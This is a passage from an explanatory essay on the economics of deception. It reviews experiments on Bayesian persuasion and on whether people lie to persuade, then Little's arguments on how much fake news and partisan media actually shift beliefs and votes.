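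Receivers also responded to commitment, so they weren't simply taking the announced plan at face value. When lying was possible and the plan made red the better guess after a message, they guessed red about 40 percentage points more often if the plan was binding than if it applied only 20% of the time.

With full commitment, whether senders can lie shouldn't matter, because they can convey the same information either way. But the correlation was 0.77 when senders couldn't lie and 0.34 when they could. A dislike of lying doesn't explain this, since it would have made senders who could lie more informative than predicted, and they were less informative. Receivers' mistakes don't explain much of it either. If senders had responded optimally to how receivers actually behaved, the correlations would have been 0.60 when lying was possible and 0.75 when it wasn't, so senders who could lie revealed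 less than was in their own interest.

Fréchette and colleagues suggest that some senders act as if they could not commit. When lying was possible and the announced plan applied 80% of the time, about 30% of the plans said "red" regardless of the color, both before and after the draw. When lying was impossible, about a third of the plans revealed every ball. The same mistake would therefore lower the average in the first case and raise it in the second. A statistical model that includes these groups of plans, along with random errors, reproduces 70 to 80% of the gap. Part of this fit is built in, because Fréchette and colleagues took the groups from the data they were trying to explain. Senders who found the task confusing and settled on a simple habit might also produce much the same plans.

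The experiment also suggests that Bayesian persuasion overstates what a sender can achieve with a real audience. In theory, the sender can get the receiver to guess red two-thirds of the time by making her indifferent between the colors. In the experiment, most receivers were more likely to guess red when the evidence for it was stronger, so a sender did better by revealing somewhat more than is optimal in theory.

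### How convincing liars expect to be

In all of these models, a sender chooses how much to distort based on how he expects the receiver to respond. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025), in *Why Don't People Lie More?*, find that people expect the truth to be more convincing than it is. In a survey of 1,011 Americans, 46% thought a car buyer would believe a seller's answer if it was true, but only 27% thought so if the same answer was a lie.

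The second experiment compared such beliefs with viewers' actual judgments. One hundred students each recorded a video about a real news story and another about an invented one, and tried to make both convincing. They expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones. The 193 viewers, who knew that half of the videos were true, believed 56% of the true ones and 52% of the false ones. They could barely tell true videos from false ones, but they weren't especially gullible, since they believed only about 54% of the videos overall.

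In the third experiment, 276 students chose which kind of video to make:

| When the sender earned money | Pay for a true video | Pay for a false video | Share who chose the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if a viewer believed him | $10 | $10 | 94% |
| Only if a viewer believed him | $10 | $20 | 67% |
| Always | $10 | $10 | 90% |
| Always | $10 | $20 | 18% |

Gneezy and Serra-Garcia argue that many senders who had to persuade a viewer told the truth because they thought it would work better. They conclude that pure dislike of lying isn't the main reason for honesty here, because most people lied when they didn't have to persuade anyone.

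But the need to persuade also makes lying less profitable. Based on the beliefs reported in the second experiment, a false video in the second row had a 51% chance of earning $20, worth $10.20 on average, while a true one had a 67% chance of earning $10, worth $6.70. Lying therefore gained only $3.50 on average, compared with a guaranteed $10 in the last row. Someone willing to give up $5 to avoid lying would tell the truth in the second row and lie in the last, even if they judged correctly how convincing the truth is.

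Given how often viewers actually believed the videos, the expected gain from lying would have been $4.80. For a sender with average beliefs, correcting his mistake would change his choice only if he valued honesty at between $3.50 and $4.80. Beliefs varied a lot, so the mistake could matter more for people who greatly overestimated the advantage of telling the truth. The experiment gives good evidence that the mistake exists, but weaker evidence that it explains most of the honesty.

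### Propaganda outside the laboratory

Viewers may believe about half of the lies they see, but Little warns against inferring from the spread of false news online that it changes people's minds. Some of its writers weren't trying to persuade anyone. Macedonian teenagers wrote false stories about Hillary Clinton in 2016 because they earned advertising money when people shared them. Leaders may also have their subordinates repeat absurd claims as a test of loyalty.

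A reader who believes a false story may hardly change her overall opinion. Little points out that if she averages many reports, each one has only a small effect. Suppose she has seen 99 accurate reports that put a politician's performance at 50 on average, and then believes a false one that puts it at 90. Her estimate rises to only 50.4. Steady slant is more dangerous. If half of 100 reports are 10 points too high and she doesn't discount them, her estimate rises to 55.

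This difference may help explain why the evidence on partisan media is stronger than the evidence on fake news. Little cites several careful studies that found partisan television and advertising affected how Americans voted, although he describes the results from other countries as mixed. For fake news, he cites a study by Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow in which people were only slightly more likely to recall false headlines that had circulated during the 2016 campaign than ones the researchers had made up. Many people who say they remember a false story may therefore never have seen it.

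The survey about the inauguration photographs showed that people don't always say what they believe. In another survey Little discusses, most Trump and Clinton voters who recalled false headlines rated them as at least somewhat accurate. But when researchers in a different study paid people for correct answers to political questions, the disagreement between the parties shrank substantially, so some of the original answers must have expressed loyalty rather than belief.

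He argued in 2018 that there was no direct evidence that fake news had a large effect and that theory made one unlikely, but this doesn't establish that fake news is harmless.

Even a clear effect on votes wouldn't prove that the audience was credulous. Exam coaching led a rational officer to admit more candidates without raising her average estimate of their ability, and slanted news could win votes in the same way. To distinguish credulity from a rational response, researchers would need to measure viewers' beliefs as well as their votes, and give viewers a reason to report their beliefs honestly.
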